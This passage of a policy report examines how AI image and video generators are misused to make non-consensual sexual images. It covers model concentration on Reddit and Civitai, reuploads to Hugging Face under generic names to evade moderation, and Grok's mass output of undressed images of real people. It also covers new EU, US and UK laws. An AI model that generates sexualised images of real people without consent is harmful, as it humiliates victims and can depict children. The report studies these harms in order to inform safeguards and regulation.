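However, small additions accumulate. If every developer compares its model only with the previous release, each can call its own contribution negligible while fakes keep getting better and easier to make. A product can also greatly increase misuse without any new technical ability, by making an existing one available to millions of people. Kapoor and colleagues don't offer the test as a complete rule for deciding whether to release a model, since it doesn't weigh the benefits of release against the risks.

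### A few models behind most sexual video

Kamachee and colleagues found that misuse of video generators is concentrated in a few models, so safeguards in any one of those can matter. They would hardly matter if misusers spread themselves evenly over hundreds of models. In October 2025 the researchers identified ten families of open-weight video generators that people had downloaded more than 10,000 times in the previous month. They considered over 50 websites, apps and chat groups, most of which gave no usable counts, and chose six Reddit forums, the model-sharing site Civitai and an archive of Civitai's material. There they counted search results for each family, separating sexual from other content.

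Alibaba's Wan came first or second for sexual content in every comparison.

| What the team counted | Wan's share of sexual results | Wan's share of other results |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit search results | 40% | 16% |
| Model variants on Civitai and the archive | 62% | 41% |
| Videos on Civitai | 94% | 91% |

On Reddit, two of the ten families accounted for 86 percent of the sexual results, one with 46 percent and the other with 40 percent.

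These figures are shares of search results, which only roughly indicate how widely a model is used. They exclude closed services and every open-weight family below the download threshold. Kamachee and colleagues had no way to count non-consensual videos separately, so they counted sexual content of all kinds, including lawful pictures of invented people. They assumed that models popular for sexual content in general are also popular for non-consensual videos. The forums were in English, and habits elsewhere may differ.

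Because this activity was so concentrated, a few developers could have affected most of it by adding safeguards, but we can't tell from this how many users would have stopped. Wan's share of ordinary videos on Civitai was almost as high as its share of sexual ones, so people probably chose it because it worked well, and those making sexual videos could have moved to the next best model family. Similarly, many users stayed with the first version of Stable Diffusion after Stability AI filtered the second.

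### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Model-sharing sites can also make misuse harder. In May 2025 Civitai banned models designed to reproduce a real person's likeness, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of non-consensual pornography, "at least temporarily".

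Users began copying the models before Civitai removed them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that by July users had uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, a large general-purpose site for sharing AI models. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000, so about one in ten had reappeared on Hugging Face within a couple of months. Both figures are minimums, and people may have kept private copies of the rest.

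The uploaders gave the files generic names, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity would not have turned them up. This kept out some casual users, but it also made the files harder for moderators to spot. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports finding such material without difficulty. According to Kamachee and colleagues, some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them.

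Nobody seems to have measured whether people made fewer sexual fakes after the ban. The ban probably helped celebrities most, because most of the deleted models depicted famous women. Even before the ban, somebody who wanted to humiliate a classmate was less likely to find a ready-made model of her on Civitai, and they could still use a nudifier app afterward.

Another site's rules can also go largely unenforced. Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without consent, but an audit by the research group AI Forensics found that only 3 percent of the hosted apps it examined moderated their own output, according to The Next Web.

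### What the piracy studies can and can't support

Kamachee and colleagues support the friction reply with research on pirated films and music. They cite Smith (2023), who concluded that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. They also cite a 2017 study by Danaher and colleagues, in which people moved towards legal sources when search engines ranked piracy sites lower. The pirated copies were still online in both cases, but some people didn't bother to look for them.

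The same increase in legal sales can reflect a large or small percentage fall in piracy, depending on how many pirates there were. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 copies of a film, and sales then rise by 12 percent because 120 former pirates each buy a copy. Those buyers are 24 percent of the pirates if there were 500, but only 2.4 percent if there were 5,000.

Piracy is probably easier to discourage than NCII and fraud. Somebody who can't find a pirated film can buy or stream it legally, but there is no lawful substitute for a fake nude of a colleague, so some people who meet an obstacle will give up and others will search harder. Removing links from search results also hinders pirates each time they look for a new film, whereas it may hinder someone making fakes only once, because one working tool can produce any number of them.

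On the other hand, some teenagers make a fake nude on impulse because the tool is in front of them. Friction could put off a larger share of them than of pirates, many of whom want the film anyway. The piracy studies are good evidence that making something harder to find still has an effect when it remains available somewhere on the internet, but 11 to 14 percent is not an estimate of g for AI-made fakes.

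### Grok and the power of a default

The best evidence about defaults comes from xAI, which had hardly any limits in place on its chatbot Grok, a closed service built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs that others had posted. The Decoder reports that the flood of images started on 31 December, after X's owner, Elon Musk, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

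Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, examined the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. She counted about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed somebody, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). She counted 7,751 in one hour on 8 January, a figure Kamachee and colleagues cite.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more. The nonprofit used AI to help classify its sample, and counts like these can't show who had consented.

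Nudifier apps and open-weight models had been available for three years by then, yet Grok produced at least 17 times as many such images an hour as the other leading sites combined. This suggests that the existing tools had not satisfied everyone who wanted them. TechSpot gives the other sites a combined average of 79 similar images an hour. Reports differ on whether 79 is the total or the average for each of five sites, but Grok's rate was at least 17 times the total in either case.

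The comparison is imperfect. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok typically refused to make nude images but would put people in revealing clothes, so many of its pictures were milder than a nudifier's. People were also joining a public spectacle, and some may have had no interest in making such images before it began. If so, a convenient product can create misuse as well as attract it from elsewhere, which supports the friction reply.

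xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying customers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that this applied by 9 January, while the separate Grok app remained free to use. On 14 January X announced that it had blocked all users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, though The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the block wasn't yet working.

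AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in around half of the images from the last week of December, but in fewer than 10 percent of those from 13 and 14 January. Most of this drop must have come before X's announcement, so the company had probably already made other changes. The number of such images may have dropped even more than their share, because fewer people could generate images.

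However, these figures cover only what Grok posted on X. AI Forensics found that Grok's website and app could still produce much more explicit images, including full nudity, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* mentions reports that the app still undressed real people. Some users may have moved there or to other tools. The mass posting of these images on X stopped, so victims no longer saw them under their own posts, but nobody counted how many people stopped making them altogether.

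Because Grok's weights were closed, xAI could change the product within days, but it had still been unsafe. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle also found that X had filed three annual reports on the risks of its services under European law, none of which assessed Grok.

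### Laws that reach developers who hold out

Central banks relied on manufacturers to accept their detector voluntarily. An AI developer that profits from having fewer restrictions than its rivals has less reason to accept safeguards voluntarily, so legislators have begun to require them.

The European Union's ban on nudification tools, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers general-purpose generators as well as apps built to make intimate images. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies to a generator if realistic intimate images of people who haven't consented are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification". The generator's supplier must have "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" those images, taking foreseeable misuse into account,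 and must be able to "correct observed or reported misuse". Jarovsky writes that the fine for a violation can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The preamble gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, teaching a model to refuse, and filtering its output. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Because the ban on NCII covers only realistic images, a generator that could draw people only as cartoons would fall outside it, which gives developers a legal reason to consider stylization.

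Whether the developer of an open-weight model complies with the ban depends largely on what counts as a significant technical modification. If deleting a safety filter is a minor change, a developer can't comply by shipping a capable model with a removable filter. A developer who filtered the training data may comply if fine-tuning counts as significant, even though users can restore the ability in minutes. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

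NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online on the day the ban began. The sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The one site that appeared to be offline was subject to Estonian law. One day is too short to judge a law, and the Commission had already asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping such tools from spreading. But Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when the Commission had not finished investigating Grok under an older one.

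Arkansas went further than most American states in April 2025 with Act 827, which lets the state's attorney general sue the developer or provider of an image generator used to make deepfakes, if the company "did not have reasonable safeguards in place". Because the law covers developers as well as people who run apps, publishing a model's weights doesn't automatically pass responsibility to the user. A court would still have to decide what safeguards are reasonable for a model that anyone can alter.

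As Kamachee and colleagues explain, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act targets intimate images that people distribute without consent, not the models that made them. It can therefore help a victim whose picture is circulating without giving developers much reason to limit their models.

British law long had the same gap. According to Transformer, a law against creating such images was on the way in late 2025, but neither Britain nor the United States had explicitly banned distributing the tools. The British government has since been legislating to ban nudification tools and planned to have the ban in place by the end of 2026. Digital Watch reports that ministers also want internet providers to block sites beyond the reach of existing law that refuse to remove such images.

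Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, can already act against the platforms. It opened an investigation of X over Grok in January and can impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on the case in October. X had changed Grok within two weeks of the first outcry, so the threat of a penalty may have had more effect than any actual penalty.

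Most of these rules work best against an identifiable company with an address and revenue. The Next Web points out that banning one app leaves the underlying model available to others. But the developer of a new app still has to find hosting, customers and a way to get paid, which takes time even when the model is free.

### How much time a limit buys

A limit on a closed model also delays misuse that no open-weight model can yet support, until somebody releases one that is good enough. For still images in 2022, the delay was four months, the time between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. Video took longer. OpenAI presented its video generator Sora in 2024, and by October 2025 ten families of open-weight video models had passed 10,000 downloads a month. Those dates don't measure the gap in quality, because a popular open-weight model may still be worse than Sora.

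A single number of months can't describe the present gap either, because different kinds of misuse need different levels of quality. For sexual still images and simple portraits, the gap has effectively closed. If a new closed generator refuses to make them, people can still make them with unrestricted models, though less conveniently and perhaps at lower quality.

The gap has narrowed considerably for video. Kamachee and colleagues write that a small fraction of the sexual deepfake videos they had seen online looked indistinguishable from real footage. They also cite the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse images, which found about 265 times as many photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 as in 2024. Closed products may still have a useful lead in longer scenes with several people and matching sound, and a limit there could delay misuse for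 longer than one on portraits.

Even a short delay can matter, because early releases stay in use. The nonprofit LAION published a huge collection of web images for training in March 2022, and a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it in December 2023. LAION released a cleaned version the following August. By then developers had trained Stable Diffusion and other models on the original, and the correction could not change copies people had already downloaded.
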